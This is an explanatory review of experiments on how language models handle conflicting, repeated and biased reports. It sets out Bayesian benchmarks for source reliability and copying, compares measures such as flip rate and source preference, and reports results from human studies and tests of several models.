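# How language models weigh conflicting and biased evidence: experimental designs, measures and findings

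## What these experiments test and the ideas they rest on

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often have to answer questions using texts that conflict. Researchers study this by giving a model reports that contradict each other, repeat each other or favor one side, and recording which answer it gives.

Suppose someone asks a model for Sarah Kim's date of birth. A civil registry lists 15 October 1986, and two social media users give 14 August 1987. Sarah Kim is fictional, so the model cannot have learned the date in training and has only these three reports. It will answer 1987 if it follows the majority and 1986 if it gives more weight to official records. Neither rule depends on whether the second user looked the date up or copied it from the first. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) used the same woman, registry and dates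 in a prompt that gave no source for the second date, and a separate test in the paper set one government source against two social media users.

These experiments test whether a model's answer depends on the reports' value as evidence or on something simpler, such as their number.

### How reports reach a model

A model can draw on its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without seeing a document, and on its context, which is the text it receives along with the question. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, list the usual contents of the context as the user's prompt, earlier turns of the conversation, documents from the web and the output of tools such as search engines. For agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, the context can also include stored memories and stored instructions for doing a task. *Navigating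 Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) deals with agents in which these contradict each other. Other models can supply text too. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, describes systems in which a coordinating program sends one document to several agents, or passes one agent's output to the next as input. Such a system can summarise, translate and reword one document so that the results look like several unrelated reports.

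Many of the documents arrive through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) introduced the term for a trained text generator joined to an external store of documents. The system searches the store for passages relevant to the question, puts them in the context and generates an answer. When the world changes, its operators can replace the store without retraining the model. The model's parameters remain unchanged, so Xu and colleagues consider it inevitable that a RAG system will retrieve documents that conflict with what the model learned.

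### Three kinds of conflict

Xu and colleagues sort the contradictions a model can meet into three types, and later papers have kept the scheme:

- Context-memory conflict: a document in the context gives one answer and the model's parametric knowledge gives another. A model trained before an election may meet a news report about the new head of government.
- Inter-context conflict: two reports in the context contradict each other, as the registry and the social media posts do.
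- Intra-memory conflict: the model's parametric knowledge is itself inconsistent, so that the same question in different words gets different answers.

Context-memory conflict has two main causes. The model's knowledge may be out of date, in which case it should trust the document, or someone may have planted false information in the document, in which case the model should keep to what it learned. A rule of always trusting the document, or always trusting memory, therefore fails in one of the two cases. Xu and colleagues argue that many proposed remedies pursue contradictory goals because their designers do not separate the two causes. The experiments have the same ambiguity, because a model counts as having "followed the context" whether it drops its earlier answer for a correct update or for a false document.

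Outdated and false documents also cause most inter-context conflict. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* includes contradictions between an agent's memory and its instructions in this category, since both end up as text in the same prompt.

Researchers have studied intra-memory conflict much less. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes these conflicts mainly to contradictions in the training data and finds only two notable earlier papers on them. The lack of research is probably partly because an experimenter can write any context in a few minutes but has to control a model's training to control what it learned.

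### Conflicting input and biased input

Evidence is conflicting when reports disagree. This can happen even if nobody selected the reports to favor one side, since two careful witnesses may remember an event differently. Evidence is biased when one side has more reports than its evidence warrants, or when a source is unreliable. Biased reports can mislead even when they all agree, as when a search returns ten pages written by the same seller. The registry case may be both conflicting and biased, depending on where the second post came from.

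Bias is harder to notice than conflict, because the evidence that would reveal it is often missing from the context. People have trouble with this too. *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017) reports experiments in which the selection process withheld some of the relevant information from participants. Some corrected for this fully, but many stated exactly the beliefs expected of someone who ignored the missing information.

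An experimenter can turn a test of conflict into a test of bias by repeating one side's evidence. With one table for each date, the evidence simply conflicts. In one condition, Schuster and colleagues showed one of the tables a second time under the same user's name, which gave that side more of the context but no new evidence.

### How much a report should count

Probability theory gives a benchmark for how much a report should change the probability of an answer. The prior is the answer's probability before seeing the evidence, and the posterior is its probability afterwards. A source's reliability is how often its reports are right.

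Suppose that only two birth dates are possible and that both are equally likely at the start. A source that is right 80% of the time, whichever date is true, reports 1987. The probability of that report is 0.8 if 1987 is true and 0.2 if it is false, so the report is four times as likely if 1987 is true. The odds on 1987 therefore rise from 1:1 to 4:1, which is a posterior of 4/5, or 0.80. A second, independent source of the same quality also reports 1987. This multiplies the odds by four again, to 16:1, and raises the posterior to 16/17, or about 0.94.

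Researchers often work with the logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, because on that scale independent reports add instead of multiplying:

| Evidence for 1987 | Odds | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the prior) | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| One report, right 80% of the time | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Two such reports, independent | 16 to 1 | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| One such report and a copy of it | 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 0.80 |

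Two sources are independent, in the sense used here, if, once the truth is fixed, an error by one makes an error by the other no more likely. Good independent sources will still usually agree, because both tend to be right. A copy is not independent of the original and adds nothing to it, since it is wrong whenever the original is. Bara shows that one cannot in general tell from the wording of reports whether they are independent, because identical reports may come from one observation or from several.

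The same arithmetic applies to the opening case. Suppose the registry is right 90% of the time and each social media user 80%. The registry's report favours 1986 by 9 to 1. If the two users found the date independently, their posts together favour 1987 by 16 to 1, and 1987 is the better answer, with a probability of 0.64. If the second user copied the first, the posts favour 1987 by only 4 to 1, and 1986 is the better answer, with a probability of 0.69. The prompt could look the same in both situations, so a model that always sides with the majority or always defers to the registry will get one of them wrong.

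The same calculation applies to unreliable sources. If a source is right half the time, or would have posted the same date whatever the truth was, its report multiplies the odds by one, so even a thousand such reports should not change the answer.

### The human studies behind the designs

Psychologists and economists developed most of these designs to study people. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) take their distinctions from research on credibility and advice, but do not assume that models share people's psychological mechanisms. Besides Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, which inspired tests with simulated peers, three lines of work matter most here.

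The oldest of these ideas concerns the credibility of the source. Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, gave Yale students short articles on four disputed topics. Some students read an article under a trusted name, and others read the same text under a distrusted one. An article on whether anyone could yet build a practicable atomic submarine was attributed to either the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 93.7% of the students had rated trustworthy, or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, which 1.3% had. Opinion shifts towards the article's position exceeded shifts away from it by 23.0% of cases under trusted names and 6.6% under distrusted ones.

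The pattern did not hold for every topic. On the future of movie theatres, a gossip columnist persuaded slightly more readers than *Fortune* magazine did, though with about thirty readers for each source that may well be chance. The students also took a quiz on the facts in the articles, and the name made hardly any difference to their scores, which were 84.0% under trusted names and 81.5% under distrusted ones. They had learned the same material but accepted it to different degrees. Zhang and colleagues make a similar separation when they test models, asking in one prompt which source has the better record and in another which answer to choose.

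A second line of research concerns repetition. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, had people rate how certain they were that 60 plausible statements were true or false, in three sessions two weeks apart. *That's just like, your opinion, man* quotes one of the false statements, "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Truth ratings rose for statements repeated across sessions, whether true or false, and stayed flat for the rest. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect. It is real but modest. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies and estimated it at 0.37 of a standard deviation after correcting for the inflated results of small studies.

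Nadarevic, Reber and colleagues (2020), in *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings*, varied repetition and source credibility together and found that their effects added up, so an exact repetition made a statement seem truer regardless of its source. One difference from models is that Hasher's participants met the repeated statement weeks later, when they might have forgotten where it came from, whereas a model usually has both copies in the same context.

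The third line of experiments tests what people do when they could remove the repetition with a little work. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) paid participants to estimate the number of items in an imaginary container. Four computers each produced an unbiased estimate. In one task these were 12, 9, 10 and 0, and the best guess is their average, 7.75. The control group saw these four estimates. The other group saw the first computer's 12, followed by 10.5, 11 and 6, which were the averages of that 12 with each of the other estimates. Participants knew how the numbers had been produced, so they could work out the original estimates. Someone who took the four numbers at face value would average them and get 9.88, because all four include the 12.

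The median answer in this task was 8 in the control group and 9.1 in the other group. The groups differed significantly in nine of ten such tasks, each time in the direction expected from double counting. Most people either corrected for the overlap almost completely or hardly corrected at all. Tripling the stakes did not reduce the error. Reducing the problem to two computers and one average nearly eliminated it, which suggests that participants could do the arithmetic but did not notice that they needed to.

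This task also shows why accuracy alone is a poor measure of how someone weighs evidence. The true number of items was 10, so the people who double-counted happened to give closer estimates. Their mistake is visible in the comparison with the control group, which had the same information in a form that needed no correction.

### The parts of an experiment

Experiments on models reuse this structure. Each has a question, a set of conflicting reports, a cue that the experimenter varies, a control condition and a recorded response.

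In the birth-date prompt, the question is about a fictional person's date of birth. The conflicting reports are two tables that differ only in that date, and the cue is the source label above each table. The control condition uses the same tables without labels. In both conditions, the recorded response is the probability the model assigns to each of the two answer letters. Schuster and colleagues subtract the control probability from the probability with labels to isolate the effect of the labels. They also run every prompt with the tables in both orders, because many models favour the first or the second table regardless of its contents.

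A cue can be any feature that may affect how much weight a report gets. Zhang and colleagues vary the source's past record, the quality of the current evidence, the independence of the reports and the time of the event, all of which are relevant to what to believe. They also vary the order of the text, which may affect a model's answer but isn't evidence. As a control for past record, they swap the records of two sources that disagree and keep the rest of the scenario fixed. If the answer doesn't change, the records had no influence on it, even if the model can name the better source when asked.

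Many studies use a forced choice, in which the model must pick one of the listed answers. This makes small effects easy to measure but hides the cases where a sensible reader would decline to answer, so Schuster and colleagues repeated part of their work with a third option, "Can't be answered". When two equally plausible tables about a fictional woman conflict, there is no correct answer, and the experimenter can only measure how far a cue shifts the choice. If the experimenter fixes each source's reliability in advance and tells the model which reports are copies, the calculation with odds gives a right answer to score the model against.

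## How to tell weighing evidence from following the majority

When every source is equally reliable and every report is independent, the majority answer is the most probable. Suppose three reports give 1987, two give 1986, and each source is right 80% of the time. Two reports on each side cancel, and the remaining report makes the odds 4 to 1 in favour of 1987. A model that answers 1987 may have weighed the reports or only counted them. The two strategies give different answers only when sources differ in reliability or some reports repeat others. To separate the strategies, an experimenter has to include one of these conditions and let the model know about it.

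### Why the model needs to know where reports come from

Bara proves that wording alone cannot show whether reports are independent. In the proof, two reports agree that a statement is true. The statement had a 50% chance of being true beforehand, and each report is right 70% of the time. If the second report is a copy of the first, the probability that the statement is true is 0.70. If the reports are independent, it is 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58, or about 0.845. A rule that uses only the text must give the same probability in both cases, and the best compromise, about 0.77, is off by 0.072 in each.

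The rule in this proof already uses the correct reliability for each report. A reader who also knew how common copying is could do better on average. If half of all such pairs contained a copy, the correct probability for a reader who couldn't tell which ones did would be 0.75, which is still too high for the pairs with a copy and too low for the independent pairs.

Similar wording can be a very unreliable sign of copying. Bara describes a test in which a program grouped reports by the similarity of their written reasoning to estimate how many separate origins they had. Rewording the reasoning changed the average number of groups by 1.43, while going from one true origin to four changed it by only 0.04.

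Researchers can say that a model double-counted two matching reports only if the prompt discloses that the match comes from copying. If the prompt gives no sign of where the reports come from, a model that treats them as independent is making an assumption that can't be called an error.

### What correlated reports are worth

Many reports are neither copies nor independent. Two journalists who read the same court file will both repeat any error in the file, but each may also misread it in their own way. When the reports are estimates of a quantity, a standard formula gives their combined worth. If the errors of any two reports have correlation ρ, then k reports are worth

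k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, trace this result to a 1985 paper by Clemen and Winkler. Bara derives it from a model in which each report's error has two parts, one from the shared document and one from the reader. The correlation ρ is then the share of the error variance that comes from the document.

| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Worth of 2 reports | Worth of 4 reports | Worth of 32 reports | Upper limit |
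|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 2 | 4 | 32 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 3.08 | 7.80 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2 |
| 1 (copies) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper limit is 1/ρ. Even a correlation of 0.1 makes 32 reports worth fewer than eight.

The formula is exact when the errors follow a normal distribution with equal variances and every pair has the same correlation. For yes-or-no reports it is an approximation. Shao and colleagues calculated the exact value for three agreeing reports from one source, each right 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.3 they are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88. (Shao and colleagues built this kind of partial dependence into a test of models, which the next section covers.)

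Bara used more than 20,000 model calls to measure what happens when a system ignores the correlation. A small language model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies. Each memo stated one division's revenue, a second's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over an earlier quarter. The model had to work out the total. Bara also made each memo's figures differ from the company's true revenue by a random amount. It then pooled the model's estimates with a statistical formula that treated them as independent, and calculated an interval that should contain the true revenue 95% of the time.

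The interval contained the true revenue for 94.0% of 300 companies with one estimate per company, but for only 26.3% with 32 estimates from the same memo. It had narrowed as if the estimates came from 32 separate memos, but the pooled estimate had hardly improved. In a second comparison, Bara kept the number of estimates at 16 and varied the number of memos they came from. Coverage rose from 40.0% with one memo to 92.7% with sixteen, the same as for a formula that accounted for shared origins. So the overconfidence came from treating related estimates as independent, not from the number of estimates.

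The formula that allowed for shared memos did much better with 32 estimates, but its coverage still fell as low as 85.0% because the model tended to repeat its mistakes when it reread a memo. By Bara's figures, the errors of two readings of the same memo had a correlation of about 0.81, which makes 32 readings equivalent to only 1.2 independent ones. A version that included this correlation kept coverage between 94.0% and 95.3%. Bara chose to test that version only after seeing the simpler one fall short, though the size of the correction came from a separate set of companies.

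The experiment measures how much double counting worsens the combined estimate. It doesn't measure how often models double count, because a formula combined the estimates and the model never saw them together. It also used only one small model and one kind of artificial memo.

### Why a large majority can be wrong

The classic argument for trusting majorities is the eighteenth-century Condorcet jury theorem. According to the theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. For example, when each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 75% of the time in a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

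But real jurors all see the same evidence. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) assume that the truth affects the votes only through this shared evidence, whereas the theorem links the truth directly to each vote. A planted fingerprint can therefore mislead every juror at once. Dietrich and List prove that as the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence misleads in one trial out of five, even a very large jury of competent people will be right only about 80% of the time. *Jury theorems*, a later review, concludes that the prediction of infallible large groups is false in almost all real applications.

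The same limit applies to ten web pages that rely on one press release and to ten runs of a language model on one document. In a related result, *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) proves that when a group of AI agents all work from the same representation of a problem, no one can tell from their outputs whether their consensus is correct or mistaken.

### A test with four conditions

A small example can distinguish several strategies. A registry that is right 80% of the time gives answer B. Social media posts, each right 60% of the time, give answer A. A and B are the only possible answers and are equally likely at the start. The experimenter tells the model these reliabilities and which posts are copies, and varies only the posts.

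The registry's report multiplies the odds on B by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. Each independent post multiplies the odds on A by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so two posts multiply them by 2.25 and four by about 5.06. One post repeated four times still multiplies the odds on A by only 1.5.

| Posts for A | Odds, B to A | Probability of B | Better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One post | 4 to 1.5 | 0.73 | B |
| Two independent posts | 4 to 2.25 | 0.64 | B |
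| Four independent posts | 4 to 5.06 | 0.44 | A |
| Four copies of one post | 4 to 1.5 | 0.73 | B |

Simpler strategies give different sets of answers:

| Strategy | One post | Two independent | Four independent | Four copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian weigher | B | B | A | B |
| Weigher who ignores copying | B | B | A | A |
| Authority follower | B | B | B | B |
| Counter of origins | tie | A | A | tie |
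| Counter of texts | tie | A | A | A |

No single condition identifies a strategy. With two independent posts, a model that counts sources answers A and a model that weighs evidence answers B, but so does a model that always trusts the registry. With four independent posts, the model that weighs evidence answers A, while the one that always trusts the registry still answers B. If the four posts are copies, the answer should be B, and a model that weighs evidence but ignores copying answers A. Participants in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment made the same mistake when they took overlapping estimates at face value. The prompts with four copies and four independent posts contain the same number of texts, so if they differ only in the statement about copying, that statement must cause any change in the answer.

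The condition with one post shows how much weight the four copies should get. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), which had language models accept or reject claims based on news reports, shows why this comparison is needed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, accepted 76% of claims backed by three copies of a report, but none when a note explained that the copies had one source. It accepted 64% of claims backed by a single unlabelled report, so the note should have lowered acceptance only to about that level. Instead, the model treated the note as a warning and rejected even true claims. Without the single-report result, the drop to zero could have passed for successful discounting. Tests with simulated peers need a similar control, in which the same answer appears without a speaker.

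The example would make a weak practical test because, with four independent posts, A is only slightly more probable than B, at 0.56 to 0.44. A model that treated the registry as 85% reliable would answer B in all four conditions and look as if it were following authority. Setting the reliabilities to 0.9 for the registry and 0.7 for the posts keeps the better answer in each condition the same and raises the probability of A with four independent posts to 0.77.

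### What the common measures record

Most studies do not compare strategies in this way. They report one or two of the following measures.

| Measure | Calculation | What the researcher needs |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization ratio | Times the model keeps its earlier answer, divided by times it keeps that answer or adopts the contradicting one | Its answer without documents |
| Flip rate | Share of questions on which the answer changes after evidence | Its answer without the evidence |
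| Flip threshold | Average number of opposing documents at which the answer first changes | Its answer without the evidence |
| Mean probability shift ("plasticity") | Average size of the change in the probability of "yes", in either direction | Its probability without documents |
| Source preference | Probability of an answer with source labels, minus its probability without them | The same reports without labels |
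| Cue-swap effect | Share choosing B when B's source has the better record, minus the share when A's source has it | The same scenario with the records exchanged |
| Majority agreement | Share of answers on the side with more documents | A count of documents on each side |
| Squared distance | (Stated probability − correct probability)² | The correct probability |

Squared distance is the only measure that requires a known correct answer. The other measures describe how a model responds to evidence, and a stronger response is not always better.

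Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, used the memorization ratio to measure how often models kept an answer from training when documents contradicted it. The ratio does not apply directly to the registry example, because the model has no earlier answer. If the model leaned very slightly towards B, though, a Bayesian weigher would keep B in three of the four conditions and score 0.75. That score looks like attachment to memory, although the registry's report was the main reason it kept B. The ratio also excludes "Uncertain" answers, which Xie and colleagues allowed, so a model that answers "Uncertain" on 90 questions, keeps its answer on eight and changes it on two scores 0.8.

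The flip threshold comes from *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026). In the registry example, the experimenter starts with B as the answer and adds posts one at a time. A Bayesian weigher switches to A at the fourth post if the posts are independent, and never switches if they are copies. A weigher who ignores copying switches at the fourth post in both cases, and someone who only counts texts switches at the second.

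Flip rate and flip threshold can appear to contradict each other. In Naphade's study, paraphrases of a single document changed the answer of Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, more often than distinct documents did (69.8% of questions against 62.9%). Yet changing the answer took more paraphrases than distinct documents on average (1.67 against 1.27). The threshold leaves out questions on which the answer never changes, and this alone could produce the pattern. For example, if six of ten questions flip after one text of either kind, and a seventh flips only with paraphrases, after five of them, then paraphrases have both the higher flip rate and the higher average threshold (1.6 against 1), even though no question took more paraphrases than distinct documents to flip.

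A small mean probability shift can mean that a model ignored the documents or that it weighed them and found them balanced. From a starting probability of 0.5, a Bayesian weigher in the registry example moves by 0.23, 0.14, 0.06 and 0.23. The shift is smallest with four independent posts, the case with the most evidence, because the two sides nearly cancel. Naphade's questions average 4.5 documents for "yes" and 4.7 for "no", so a careful reader might not move far on many of them either.

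The measure also ignores direction, so a move against the evidence counts as much as a move with it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) compared reports introduced by "Someone said that" with the same reports presented as something the model had learned. The first wording made most models move slightly less, but it also made some updates go against the evidence. For OLMo 2, the share of updates that did so rose from 16% to 22%.

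Both flips and probability shifts depend on where the model started. A report that favours an answer by 4 to 1 should raise its probability from 0.50 to 0.80, or from 0.10 to 0.31. The first change is larger and may flip the answer, but the evidence is equally strong in both cases. On the log-odds scale both shifts are 1.39. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, use this scale to separate the pull of the new evidence from the weight a model leaves on its earlier view:

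final log-odds = w × earlier log-odds + shift from the evidence

A Bayesian gives its own earlier view a weight of w = 1. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis measured values of w between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models gave too little weight to what they would have answered on their own. With w = 0.5, earlier odds of 9 to 1 against an answer shrink to 3 to 1, and a single report favoring that answer by 4 to 1 reverses them. A flip rate would record the reversal without showing whether the model overrated the report or underrated its own earlier view.

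### Measures that compare matched prompts

Source preference and the cue-swap effect avoid some of these problems because they compare two prompts that differ in one respect. However, a worse strategy can still get a higher source preference score. In the registry example with one post, someone who sees no labels should give each answer a probability of 0.5. With the labels and reliabilities, a Bayesian weigher gives B 0.73, a preference of 0.23 for the registry, while an authority follower who puts all the probability on B has a preference of 0.5. Schuster and colleagues label their sources but do not state how reliable the sources are, so their measure can show which source a model favours but not whether the model favours that source too much.

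Zhang and colleagues measure the cue-swap effect by exchanging the records of two sources, one with seven correct reports out of eight and the other with four. In the registry example, a similar exchange would make the post right 80% of the time and the registry 60%. With one post, a Bayesian weigher would then switch from B to A, an effect of 100 percentage points, while someone who trusts the registry because of its name would not switch. With four independent posts, the exchange should have no effect, because A is the better answer both before and after it. An effect of zero therefore shows neglect of the record only if the exchange should have changed the answer. Zhang and colleagues assign no right answer to their unresolved conflicts and treat the effect as a description of what influences a model.

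### Why majority agreement proves little

In the registry example, most texts support A in three conditions: two independent posts, four independent posts and four copies. A counter of texts agrees with the majority in all three, a weigher who ignores copying in two, a Bayesian weigher in one, and an authority follower in none, so the rate of agreement separates the strategies well. But in a test where all sources are independent and equally reliable, the first three strategies would all agree with the majority 100% of the time.

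A model can also agree with the majority without using the documents, if what it learned in training happens to match the majority's answer. Naphade reports majority agreement for four models, which sided with the larger group of documents on 68% to 73% of questions. For Llama 3.1 70B the figure was 69%, but the documents changed its answer on only 12.1% of questions, so it must already have agreed with the majority on at least 57% before it saw any documents. To find out how much the majority matters, a researcher has to measure agreement without documents too, or reverse the majority on the same question and see whether the model's answer changes too.

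### Distance from the correct probability

If the experimenter knows how the reports were produced, each answer has a correct probability, and researchers can measure how far the model's stated probability is from it. Shao and colleagues use the squared distance. With four copies of one post, the correct probability of B is 0.73. Someone who weighs the reports but ignores the copying would say 0.44, a squared distance of 0.08. A model that says 0.98 picks the right answer and would get full marks for accuracy, but its squared distance is 0.06, nearly as large.

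The squared distance has a useful connection to the Brier score, a common way to grade forecasts. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and what turned out to be true, coded as 1 or 0. If b is the correct probability and q the stated one, the expected score is

b(1 − b) + (q − b)²

The first part is uncertainty that no answer can remove. With four copies it is 0.20, so even someone who weighs the evidence perfectly scores 0.20 on average, while someone who ignores copying scores 0.28. When a researcher gives a model the same questions under two prompts, the first part is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the difference between their scores. Shao and colleagues point out that this allows a fair comparison on real questions with known answers, even if nobody can calculate the correct probabilities. However, chance in the outcomes adds noise, so the comparison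 needs more questions.

### How the test format can change the result

In a forced choice, a model that counts origins has to pick an answer even when the count is tied, as when the registry disagrees with a single post. If it picks B, it looks like a model that weighs evidence in a Bayesian way. An option to abstain would distinguish the two, but models differ widely in how much they use it. When Schuster and colleagues offered a "Can't be answered" option for conflicting tables without source labels, Qwen2.5 32B gave it an average probability of 59.4% and OLMo 2 32B gave it 0.2%. Preferences among source types were more stable, with 11 of 13 models keeping the ranking they had in the forced choice.

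The listed options can also reveal information about the answer. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) showed that models can often answer questions from popular multiple-choice benchmarks without seeing the question. In a test of conflicting evidence, a run with the options but without the reports would show how much of a model's preference existed before it saw the reports.

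The order of the passages can matter even more. Xie and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, had a memorization ratio of 33% when the passage supporting its earlier answer came first and 83% when the contradicting passage came first. With the order randomised, the ratio was 58%. Order largely decided the answer, but the 58% figure alone would suggest only a mild preference for memory. A study that runs every case in both orders still needs to report the results for each order separately, because otherwise a model that always picks the first passage looks evenly balanced. Position bias can also mask the effect under study. Schuster and colleagues found that models with stronger position bias tended to show weaker source preferences.

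The last choice is how to record the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can record the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" or take the answer from the text the model writes. Schuster and colleagues used token probabilities, which do not vary from run to run and can reveal a preference too weak to change the written answer.

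The two methods can give different impressions of the same model. Suppose a model assigns the correct probability, 0.56, to A when the registry faces four independent posts. Its token probabilities show a near tie, but if it always writes the most probable token, it answers A every time and looks certain. If it samples tokens according to their probabilities, it answers A in 56% of runs. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025), a paper on how models use pronouns, analyses this gap formally and finds that it depends on how far the most probable token dominates the others.

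Token probabilities can also miss the answer altogether. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this happens. A model may begin with a phrase such as "I believe", so that its first token is not an answer letter. Or it may begin with "A possible answer could be C", where the first token can be mistaken for a choice of A. Researchers usually rescale the probabilities of the answer letters to add up to one, which can conceal the problem. If "A" has a probability of 0.012 and "B" has 0.008, rescaling turns them into 0.60 and 0.40, even though there was a 98% chance that the first token would be something else.

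*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) notes that when a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of its first token does not measure the probability of its final answer. Token probabilities may also be unavailable. *MORABLES* (2025) could not obtain them for Claude 3.5, Gemini Flash 2.0 or two reasoning models.

A third option is to ask the model to write down a probability, but this is a separate measurement and may not match the token probabilities. Naphade defines the mean probability shift using rescaled token probabilities, but one of the study's prompts asks the model to write out probabilities for "yes" and "no", so it is unclear which of the two some results use. For Llama 3.1 70B, the mean shift was 0.0074, yet the answer changed on 12.1% of questions. If both figures describe the same probabilities, those for the changed answers shifted by at most about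 six percentage points on average, so nearly all of them must have started close to 50%. Otherwise, the written answers and the probabilities did not change together.

When only written answers are available, researchers can estimate a model's leanings by running the same prompt many times. This takes many runs when the correct probability is near one half. Telling a share of 56% from an even split requires a margin of error of about six percentage points, which takes about 260 runs.

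## Experiments in which the right answer can be calculated

Some researchers invent small worlds in which they set how reliable each source is and state it in the prompt. A short program can then compute the correct posterior probability and compare it with each of the model's answers. This calculation is not possible for real events, because nobody knows exactly how often a newspaper is wrong about a company's revenue, or how often two newspapers share a mistake. Because the worlds are invented, the model also cannot have learned the answers in training.

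### A world with two sources and six reports

Shao and colleagues built worlds in which a hidden state is either 0 or 1. The prompt gives the prior probability that the state is 1 (0.25, 0.50 or 0.75) and lists six reports, three from each of two sources. A typical report reads "The state is 1." The model answers with its probability that the state is 1.

Each source has its own reading of the state, which may be wrong, and each of its three reports either repeats that reading or flips it. Any single report is right 65% of the time in every world, but the errors arise at different stages. If a source's reading is always right and all the errors come from flips, its three reports err independently. If the reading is right 65% of the time and is never flipped, all three reports are the same. Shao and colleagues measured this dependence as the correlation between two reports from one source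 being correct, and set it to 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 1. They created 744 worlds at each level, or 2,976 in total.

At a correlation of 0.3, a source's reading is right with probability 0.749, and each report flips it with probability 0.199. Suppose all three reports from one source support 1. If the state really is 1, either the reading was right and no report flipped it, or the reading was wrong and all three did:

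0.749 × 0.801³ + 0.251 × 0.199³ = 0.387

If the state is 0, the two reliabilities of the reading change places:

0.251 × 0.801³ + 0.749 × 0.199³ = 0.135

The three reports therefore favour 1 by 0.387 to 0.135, or about 2.87 to 1. Starting from even odds, the correct posterior is 0.741. It would be 0.865 if the reports were independent and 0.65 if they were copies of one report. On the log-odds scale, the second report at this correlation adds 0.53 of an independent report and the third adds 0.18, which together with the first gives the total of 1.70 mentioned earlier.

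When a source's reports split two to one, the two that contradict each other cancel, which leaves exactly one report's worth of evidence at any correlation below 1. The correlation matters only when a source's reports all agree.

### How close the models came

Shao and colleagues gave these worlds to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. They estimated how much weight each model gave to a source whose three reports agreed. The table shows the probability that each model's weight would produce from even odds, for prompts that list the reports without further advice.

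| Correlation within the source | Worth of three agreeing reports | Correct probability | Opus 5.5 and Sol | Haiku 5.5 | Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 1.70 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.688 | 0.688 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.650 | 0.650 | 0.86 | 0.52 |

Opus's answers were within 0.001 of the correct posterior in 2,974 of the 2,976 worlds, and Sol's were in 2,975. Both models also passed a separate check in which the experimenters replaced one report with either a new report, a verbatim copy or a paraphrase, and labelled the copy and the paraphrase as such. The models gave the new report the correct weight and treated the copy and the paraphrase alike.

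Haiku gave agreeing reports too much weight at every level. When the three reports were certain to match, it gave them the weight of 2.9 independent reports. In that case, its average squared distance from the correct posterior was 0.031, about the same as the 0.030 for a program that treats all six reports as independent.

Luna made the opposite mistake. More than half of its answers simply repeated the prior. With independent reports, its average squared distance was 0.079, whereas repeating the prior every time would have given 0.075. It would have done slightly better by ignoring the reports altogether. (The weights in the table describe Haiku and Luna only roughly, because neither followed a consistent rule.)

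In one of their two preregistered tests, Shao and colleagues found that the weights, averaged over the four models, changed with the correlation in a way that a model ignoring it could not produce. This was mainly because of Opus and Sol. The results for Haiku and Luna were each compatible with no response to the correlation.

The gap can't be attributed to model size alone, because Opus and Sol could reason before answering, at a low setting, while the experimenters had turned reasoning off for Haiku and Luna. Haiku could still write out some working before its answer. In an exploratory follow-up, its near-exact answers fell from 375 to 75 of 998 when the prompt told it not to do so. The prompts contain every number in the calculation, so a high score shows that a model can do the calculation when someone else has set it up, but not whether it would discount a rewritten press release unprompted.

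### When counting each source once makes answers worse

A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested a version that told the model to use only each source's earliest original report. All six reports stayed in the prompt. Most earlier tests of double counting used exact repeats, for which this rule is correct, so they could not measure the harm it does when later reports add new information.

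When the reports were independent, the instruction raised the average squared distance for Opus and Sol from almost zero to 0.044, because both models followed it perfectly. Three reports from one source can still have unrelated errors, and in that case each deserves full weight.

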